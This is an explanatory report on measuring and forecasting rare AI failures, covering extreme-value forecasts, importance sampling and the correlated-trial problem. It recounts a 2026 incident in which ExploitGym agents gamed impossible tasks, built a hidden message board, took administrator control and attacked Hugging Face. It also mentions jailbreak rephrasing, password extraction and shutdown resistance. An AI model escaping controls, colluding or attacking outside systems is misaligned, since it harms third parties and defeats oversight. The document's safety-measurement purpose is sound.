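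Giving an unreleased agent access to real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. An AI judge compared a real and a simulated version of each task's final stage and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this setting, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

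This is good evidence that the typical simulated task is realistic. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, which may depend on an unusual response from a real system that the imitation would not produce. The sample is also smaller than the chat sample. By the rule of three, if a given failure never occurred in 120,000 tasks, its rate would be below one in 40,000.

A rate per task also differs from a rate per action. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of deleting something important, a task with 300 actions has about a 0.3% chance. An agent could therefore look very safe per action and still regularly delete important things at a company that runs thousands of tasks a day.

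Agents already do a large share of the work in some settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) "across the company", which seems to refer to use inside OpenAI. A failure rate from ordinary ChatGPT conversations covers very little of this kind of use.

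### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample its users' private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT's models.

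Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

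For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, the public data produced errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Here too, sample size limits how low a rate can be measured. By the rule of three, that limit is about 0.003% for 100,000 replies. The threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 is almost the same, but only by coincidence, because it comes from a sample seven times as large and requires at least ten cases.

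Public data also let researchers compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misaligned replies. A failure that appears in none of 10,000 replies could still occur in almost one in 3,300. The OpenAI model may also have favoured its own company's models, though replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking. The results help to rank the models on a shared set of old prompts, but they don't show how often other companies' users encounter misbehaviour today.

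### When the grader makes mistakes

A larger sample lowers the detection floor only if the grader is accurate enough. Let p be the true rate of a misbehaviour, d the chance that the grader flags a real case, and f the chance that it flags a harmless reply. The share of replies it flags is

p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the true misbehaviour rate is one in a million and the grader catches every case, but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. In a million replies, it would flag one real case and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of replies flagged would be about 100 times the true rate.

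The same grader would work well for a common misbehaviour. At a true rate of one in 1,000, it would flag ten real cases for every false alarm. Several of the rates that OpenAI measured are around one in 10,000, and at that rate about half of the replies the grader flagged would be false alarms.

Collecting more data is a very inefficient solution. Even if OpenAI knew the false alarm rate exactly, it would need about 400 million replies before the real cases raised the count by two standard errors. In practice it would have to estimate the false alarm rate, and a 1% error in that estimate would be as large as the misbehaviour rate it was trying to measure.

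Checking the flagged replies a second time works much better. A person could read all 101 in an afternoon and pick out the real case, if it was recognisable. But this would not find cases the grader missed, which remain among almost a million unflagged replies. To estimate how many cases the grader misses, OpenAI would need a separate set of known cases that resemble the ones in real use.

Accurate forecasts do not show that the grader is accurate. The same grader labels both the simulated replies and the real ones, so it can make the same mistakes in both. If it missed half of all misbehaviour before and after the release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both were half the true rate.

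Some of the grader's labels also depend on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if that reasoning indicates that the model did not believe what it told the user. If a later model's written reasoning stopped showing this disbelief, its measured rate would be lower, even if it gave users just as much false information.

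## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in 10 million ChatGPT replies would probably not appear in a sample of 700,000. But developers can measure how likely each test query was to cause a failure, even when the reply was harmless.

Engineers cannot repeat one landing 10,000 times in the same weather with an equally tired crew, and some of the attempts might kill people. But a language model can answer the same query 10,000 times from the same starting point. The answers differ because the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks each token at random according to those probabilities. The share of answers that show a particular unwanted behaviour estimates the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour.

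Some models that look safe when they answer each request once look much less safe when they answer it thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When the software always picked the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

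An automated grader judged these answers. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would leave about 63% of the requests with at least one flagged answer. Its real false alarm rate was probably lower, because it flagged answers to only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

### From test queries to a forecast

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is usually higher than the highest among 100. If it rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows, developers can extend the trend. They can work out the likely shape of the trend from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same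 theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one in two has 0.37. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line through the scores always gives a valid probability.

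Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Among n queries, we expect about one to be in the top 1/n, so the highest score should be near the point where S = 1/n. Substituting this and solving for the score gives

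ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

To find a and b, they take the ten highest scores from m test queries. The highest has a share of 1/m, the next 2/m, and so on up to 10/m. They fit a line to these ten points by least squares, read ψ(n) from the line for a larger n, and convert that value back into a probability.

The straight line depends on an assumption about the most dangerous queries. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and a straight line fits only one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting this pattern, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

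### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. Asking each query once would almost certainly produce no failures. To keep the arithmetic short, this example draws the line through only these two points.

The tenth-highest query marks the top 1/100 and the highest marks the top 1/1,000. The score rises by 0.41 between them, from −2.63 to −2.22, so each further tenfold increase in queries adds another 0.41. When the probability is written as a power of ten, each of these rises divides the exponent by 1.5, as in the first step from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

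| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability, as a power of ten | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10^(−6) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10^(−4) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^(−2.67) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^(−1.78) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 10^(−1.19) | 6.5% |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 10^(−0.35) | 45% |

The same line also gives the chance that at least one answer will fail, which is about 12% if users ask 100,000 queries once each. Most of that chance comes from queries more dangerous than any in the test.

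The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest probability in the test had been about three in 100,000 instead of ten in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them, but the other 990 queries have no effect on the slope.

### Tests of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of information. The researchers made forecasts from small sets of these queries and compared them with the highest probabilities in much larger sets.

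Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Such errors matter little when the forecast and the true probability are both negligible, such as 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁶, but they matter a great deal if the true probability is one in 100.

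Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of the misuse forecasts. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so in 72%.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, while varying the standing instructions that tell it what kind of assistant to be. On individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were wrong by about five percentage points on average, and about 24% were underestimates. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

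For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each piece of information and calculated the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence. This takes one pass through the model, whereas measuring a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling takes millions of answers to a single query. But a model can output the same information in many different words, so the true elicitation probability is higher than the calculated one.

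In a smaller test, researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise gave errors of about a factor of three.

The forecast concerns only queries like those in the test, so how long 90,000 queries take to arrive depends on how common such queries are. ChatGPT receives 3 billion messages a day. If one in a million seeks a particular piece of dangerous information, 90,000 such messages take about a month to arrive. For a failure that any message could cause, such as an invented fact, 90,000 messages arrive in less than three seconds, and forecasting from 900 queries to a day's traffic requires a more than three-million-fold extrapolation. The largest increase that Jones and colleagues tested was about a thousandfold.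 They expect that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but they have not tested this.

### When the test misses a dangerous kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out why the forecasts are usually too high and when they are too low. The method overestimates on average even when the highest scores follow a perfectly straight line. The fit treats the scores as exact and the ranks as uncertain, although the scores are the part that varies by chance from one test set to another. This tends to make the fitted line too shallow, so it reaches a share of 1/n at too high a score.

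The size of this bias depends on how fast the scores rise. In the worked example, if the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.7%, the true highest probability would typically be about 0.5%. The bias grows as the forecast extends further beyond the test. It makes forecasts too high, which is the safer direction, and helps to explain why fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were underestimates.

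A much more dangerous error can occur if the queries are a mixture of two kinds. Suppose that almost all are ordinary, but a small share ε belongs to a kind that is far more likely to make the model fail. The chance that this kind is absent from m test queries but present among n deployment queries is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If one query in 20,000 is of the dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none, and a deployment of 100,000 queries is almost certain to contain at least one. The chance of both is about 94%. When the test contains no dangerous queries, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary ones, and the fitted line may be very accurate for ordinary queries while containing no information about dangerous ones.

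Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a small model instructed never to reveal a secret password. Most prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract it, and a few came from a computer search for the most effective attack. In one example, the worst of 1,998 prompts was forecast to have a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

By the rule of three, a kind of query that does not appear among 1,000 randomly drawn queries probably makes up less than 0.3% of all queries. But at 3 billion messages a day, 0.3% is 9 million messages. Fitting the line more carefully cannot lower this limit, though a larger or more varied test can.

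Schwarzer and Niekum also tried to make the model itself more predictable by training it to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 for the password model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but by a factor of only about 1.4 for a model with 8 billion parameters. The training prompts included the rare, dangerous kind, so the result does not show that the training would help with a kind of dangerous prompt that nobody had thought of.

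Forecasts for real conversations can be too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum scored English conversations from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, on several measures, including reply length and toxicity. They then used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest scores among 50,000. The highest toxicity score was well below its forecast on average, but the highest score on a measure based on how improbable the text was exceeded its forecast. A developer therefore cannot assume that the usual bias towards caution applies to every kind of failure.

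### Importance sampling

Forecasts like these require each query's elicitation probability, which may be too small to measure by direct sampling. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. Researchers alter the model so that it fails often, sample answers from the altered version, and correct the estimate for the alteration.

Let p(x) be the original model's probability of writing answer x, and q(x) the altered model's. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. After k answers from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

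(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the original model writes a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one writes it half the time. Each time the altered model writes it, we count 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a failure. We would expect 250 failures in 500 answers from the altered model, which gives 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the original model's rate. There would probably be none in 500 answers from the original model.

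Angell and colleagues alter the model by comparing its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to its activity as it writes. They tune the strength of this addition to keep the correction stable. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

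The evidence is weaker for the lowest probabilities. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, in which a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one failure. A single failure is consistent with any rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. They also left out queries with no failures in the direct sample, so the comparison does not test estimates for the safest queries.

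Importance sampling can also give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model writes harmful answer A once in 100,000 attempts and harmful answer B nine times in 100,000, for a total of one in 10,000. The altered model writes A half the time but B only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will almost certainly contain about 250 copies of A and none of B, and the estimate will be about ten times too low. If B does appear once, it will count as nine failures, and the estimate will be about 180 times too high. The average estimate over a huge number of repetitions will be correct, even though almost every estimate is about ten times too low.

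The researchers could not detect this from most samples, because the copies of A would all have the same weight and the estimate would look very precise. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) likewise say of their own method that the weights of the failures in a sample cannot prove that the sample covers all the ways to fail.

Long answers make the problem worse because the correction is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities at every token. If the ratio were 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the correction would be about 21,000. An agent may write far more than 1,000 tokens in one task.

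### Later methods

Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of its activity, training it to fail more often while penalising it for departing too far from the original. For simple events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. After training, they used 128 answers for each estimate on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million, about 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether an update has halved the rate.

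*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the fact that safety training shifts a model's token probabilities in a particular direction. ALE pushes the probabilities in the opposite direction until failures become common. In one example, a model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. When the researchers pushed the probabilities far enough, 124 of 1,024 answers used an insecure comparison.

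ALE then extrapolates the failure rate back to the unaltered model. The logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α, a measure of how far the researchers have pushed the model, over part of the range. They calculate the slope at the chosen point from the failures' token probabilities, which indicate how quickly each failure would become rarer as the push weakens. One graded batch therefore gives both the failure rate and the slope at that point, whereas an earlier method needed several batches. Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000.

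The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same batches. The table shows six of the 12 estimates for longer pieces of code, where failures can take several forms. An entry of 1 matches the direct count exactly. "Coverage" is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the failures in the altered sample.

| Failures per 10,000 answers, by direct count | Coverage | ALE's estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
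|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 290 | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Importance sampling was very accurate when coverage was high, but wrong by a factor of up to 77 when it was low. ALE was less affected by coverage but made large errors of its own, because the line is not always straight. Calculating coverage requires direct counts, so a developer who finds direct counting impractical won't know which method to trust. However, a large disagreement between the two estimates does show that at least one of them is wrong.

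Weighted ensemble sampling works without altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write many answers at once, and they pause it at intervals to compare the unfinished ones. They copy answers from rare groups that may be heading towards a failure and drop some from common groups. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so the final estimate is right on average however they choose the groups.

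On a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best version of the weighted ensemble method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and a version that grouped answers only by how bad they already looked was less efficient than direct sampling. But researchers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of a failure. In one test, the weighted ensemble estimates for the widest definition were within about 14% of the direct count, while two methods designed around the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

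These methods are hard to rank because the studies use different models and failures. The studies also differ in how they count the resources each method uses, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this choice can change the ranking. Yang, Reichherzer, Liu and their colleagues tested only models much smaller than the frontier models of late 2026.

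### What the methods require

All of these methods need someone to name the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues chose sentences and key terms to look for, and Angell and colleagues needed examples of unsafe behaviour to alter their models. Nobody would have thought to measure how often a model uses its web browser as a calculator before GPT-5.1 began doing it. Even weighted ensembles, which let researchers change the definition of a failure later, can count only failures that the new definition describes.

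To use these methods, developers also need to know what users will ask. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for one exact wording, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

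Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, and the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work for requests on new subjects.

Attackers also choose their queries rather than drawing them at random from a fixed set. In the worked example, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries had a 1.7% chance of producing a failure. An attacker who found that query and sent it 200 times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The forecast assumes that users send each query once and do not learn from the answers.

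A forecast holds only while the model and its settings stay the same, so developers need to measure the elicitation probabilities again after each change. For an agent, they would also need a realistic simulation of its tools, like the one OpenAI built for coding tasks. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's side of a long conversation, but they tested only single replies.

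## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: how many failures was it?

Forecasts from elicitation probabilities treat each reply as a separate trial, unaffected by other copies of the model. But copies of OpenAI's models strongly affected one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 1,200 communicated through a channel OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models and data. The failure rate was anywhere from 58% to one in 30,000, depending on what counts as a failure and what counts as a trial.

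### What happened

The most detailed outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

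An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages in a service that all the agents used to download software. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the grader to check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

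The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the main attack began. Until then, OpenAI's count of outside break-ins by its agents would have been too low.

### Choosing the numerator and the denominator

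Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes one intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". Counting one failure makes sense for the company, which suffered one break-in however many agents took part, but someone who wants to know how often a copy of the model will join an attack can reasonably count 700.

A wider definition, which counts each time agents gained access they should not have had, gives at least five failures between May and July. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet in May, took administrator control of the download service in June and again in July, broke into Hugging Face, and took control of an OpenAI research cluster. Even these were not separate events, because in the last case agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind.

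The denominator is also unclear, partly because OpenAI has not published some of the numbers. The table assumes 30,000 agents, five experiments and five models. The period runs from 8 May to 20 July, starting when an agent made the earliest attempt in OpenAI's account to get around the controls.

| Failures | Trials | Failure rate | 95% interval, if the trials were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
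| 700 agents | 1,200 agents that used the message board | 58% | 56% to 61% |
| 2 models | 5 models | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 1 break-in | 5 experiments | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 700 agents | 30,000 agents | 2.3% | 2.2% to 2.5% |
| 1 break-in | 30,000 agents | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400 |
| 1 break-in | 2.4 months | 0.4 per month | 0.01 to 2.3 per month |

The highest rate per agent is 17,500 times the lowest, a difference of more than four orders of magnitude. Ordinary chat replies could not have produced this failure, so it would be meaningless to divide one break-in by the 200 billion or so messages that ChatGPT handled over the same period. Doing so would widen the range by almost seven more orders of magnitude.

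The monthly rate has a different unit, so it cannot be ranked against the others. It probably also overstates the long-run rate, because the period it covers starts when the trouble started.

These rates lead to very different predictions. Suppose OpenAI next tests 100 agents. If each has an independent 2.3% chance of attacking an outside company, there is a 91% chance that at least one will. At one break-in per 30,000 agents, the chance is 0.3%. Neither prediction is reliable, because the result would depend heavily on whether the agents could find one another.

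### Why the agents were not independent

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The agents also had similar instructions, worked on tasks from the same benchmark and used the same download service. Many made the same wrong assumption about the grader.

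The agents also influenced one another directly. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the time. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A single agent sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to that agent.

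At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But the participation rate rose from 20% to over 90% within hours, so each agent's likelihood of joining was not fixed.

Truly isolated copies of one model can serve as independent trials for estimating how often that model attacks outside systems in this test, even though they share weights, just as repeated answers to one query can. But for estimating how often newly trained models do so, thousands of copies are a sample of only one model.

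### Effective sample size

Effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the correlated ones observed. Suppose there are n trials in separate groups of m, and any two trials in the same group have correlation r. A correlation of zero means that one agent's behaviour reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of one means that they always behave alike. If 2% of agents attack on average and r is 0.5, learning that one agent attacked raises the chance for another in its group to

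0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 51%

To find the effective sample size, score each trial as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each score has variance v = p(1 − p). A group's total has a variance of mv from the individual trials, plus m(m − 1)rv from the pairs that tend to fail together. Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

v × [1 + (m − 1)r] / n

With N independent trials, the variance would be v/N. Setting the two equal gives

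N = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

For 1,200 agents in one group with a correlation of 0.5, this is

1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.5) ≈ 2

The 1,200 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more agents to the same group hardly helps, because a group can never provide more information than 1/r independent trials, where r is the correlation between its agents. With a correlation of 0.5, a million agents would still provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

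| Correlation | Effective sample size, one group of 1,200 | Effective sample size, 120 separate groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 1,101 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 632 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 218 |
| 1 | 1 | 120 |

Correlation also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If none of the 1,200 agents had attacked, and they were independent, the rule of three would put the attack rate below 0.25%. With an effective sample size of two, the upper bound would be about 78%. This calculation is approximate, but it shows how little a large test without failures may establish.

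The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. The July records are not enough to estimate the true correlation, because it depends on how much the attack rate varies between groups, and these agents were in effect one group. An estimate would require several groups that had no contact with one another.

### Crews and aircraft designs

Failures by two airline crews on separate flights are much closer to independent. If a crew in Oslo lands too fast, a crew in Lima is no more likely to do the same, because the crews are different people flying in different weather, and neither knows what the other is doing.

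Their aircraft may be less independent, because every aircraft of one type can have the same design fault, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed. Even a tiny correlation matters over enough flights. If the correlation between any two flights by the same type were one in a million, a million flights would provide about as much information as 500,000 independent ones, and no number of flights by that type could provide more than a million independent ones would. The world fleet's record is more informative because it combines many types.

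A fault shared across a fleet of aircraft usually needs something to trigger it on a particular flight, such as a broken sensor. These triggers tend to occur at different times, so regulators may have a chance to ground the fleet after the first accident. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours. The download service let the agents communicate with each other, and many already had the same reason to use it.

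### Making the trials more independent

Developers could give each agent its own copy of every service it uses, so that no agent can leave anything for another to find. They could also vary the tasks and instructions, and spread the tests over time so that one temporary fault does not affect every test. To learn about AI models in general, they would need to test models that different teams trained in different ways. OpenAI says it is creating more isolated test environments, though mainly for security.

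But tests of isolated agents cannot measure how often a group would attack. For that, each trial has to be a whole group.

For example, a developer could divide 30,000 agents into 100 separate groups of 300 and let the agents communicate only within their group. If no group attacked anything, the rule of three would put the chance of an attack below 3% per group. This limit is much weaker than the one in 10,000 per agent that the rule would give for 30,000 independent agents, but it covers attacks that arise when agents communicate. It would apply only to that model and to groups of about that size.

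### What one event can reveal

One event is very poor evidence of a failure's rate, but it can show that the failure is possible and reveal its causes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this set was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the break-in, and it does not require a second break-in because it compares tasks within the event.

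OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Even if that combination was rare, its parts were not. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the download service since May. In late June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of AI misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

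Precursors like these can also reveal a trend. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. This increase could have served as a warning.

The investigation also showed how much the failure rate depends on the conditions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into systems outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. The risk of a group attack may fall by much less. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way in and sharing it with the rest. About 30 agents would do so, and an attack would be almost certain. If each agent's chance were a hundred times lower, there would still be a 26% chance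 that at least one agent would find and share a way in.

The investigation behind these findings had several limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover more than 90% of the activity on the message board. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They also agreed to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

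They also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. With access, they could have repeated the whole event with the same model in a sealed copy of the original systems, an experiment that is impossible after an air crash. Each repeat would be a new trial of the group. If ten repeats produced ten break-ins, the 95% interval for the chance of a break-in under those conditions would run from 69% to 100%. Investigators could then remove the impossible tasks or the message board and see how much the rate fell.

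## Successive model generations as trials

Investigators would learn little about OpenAI's next model by rerunning the July test with the same internal model, even many times. For questions about newly trained models, the natural trial is a whole model generation, and there have been very few generations.

### How many generations, and how long they last

A model generation is a newly trained frontier model that replaces or outperforms its predecessor. The simplest way to count generations is by whole version numbers. From 2020 to December 2026, OpenAI released four generations (GPT-3 to GPT-6), Anthropic five (Claude 1 to Claude 5) and Google four (Gemini 1 to Gemini 4), for a total of 13.

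Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, and another definition of a generation can give a very different count. Anthropic has five trials if counted by version number, but its *Model deprecations*, a customer page on when older models will stop working, lists 38 models. Counting all 38 as trials is misleading because many are minor updates or smaller models from the same generation, which probably share many faults. Even the 13 generations across the three companies carry less information than 13 independent trials would, because the companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text.

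The table shows how long eight models were available to software developers.

| Model | Released | Retired | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | January 2024 | 43 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
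| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

The retirement dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic. The date for GPT-3 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, and the date for GPT-5 comes from *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Another thread on OpenAI's forum gives the date for GPT-4o.

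An AI model is the newest of its line for a much shorter time than an airliner is. Anthropic released eight Opus models between May 2025 and September 2026, so each was the latest Opus for about ten weeks on average.

Airliners fly for decades, which exposes a design to conditions that rarely arise. Concorde carried passengers for 24 years before its crash, and the cargo jet that lost an engine at Louisville was 34 years old. If a model would fail badly in a kind of financial crisis that happens about once a decade, it would have only an 11% chance of encountering one in 14 months of service, however many queries it answered.

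Retiring a model also limits what outsiders can learn later. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites cost and complexity as the reasons for withdrawing old models. The company keeps their weights but acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. If a new kind of failure appears in 2027, outside researchers may be unable to check whether Claude Opus 4 had it too.

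### What a run of successes implies

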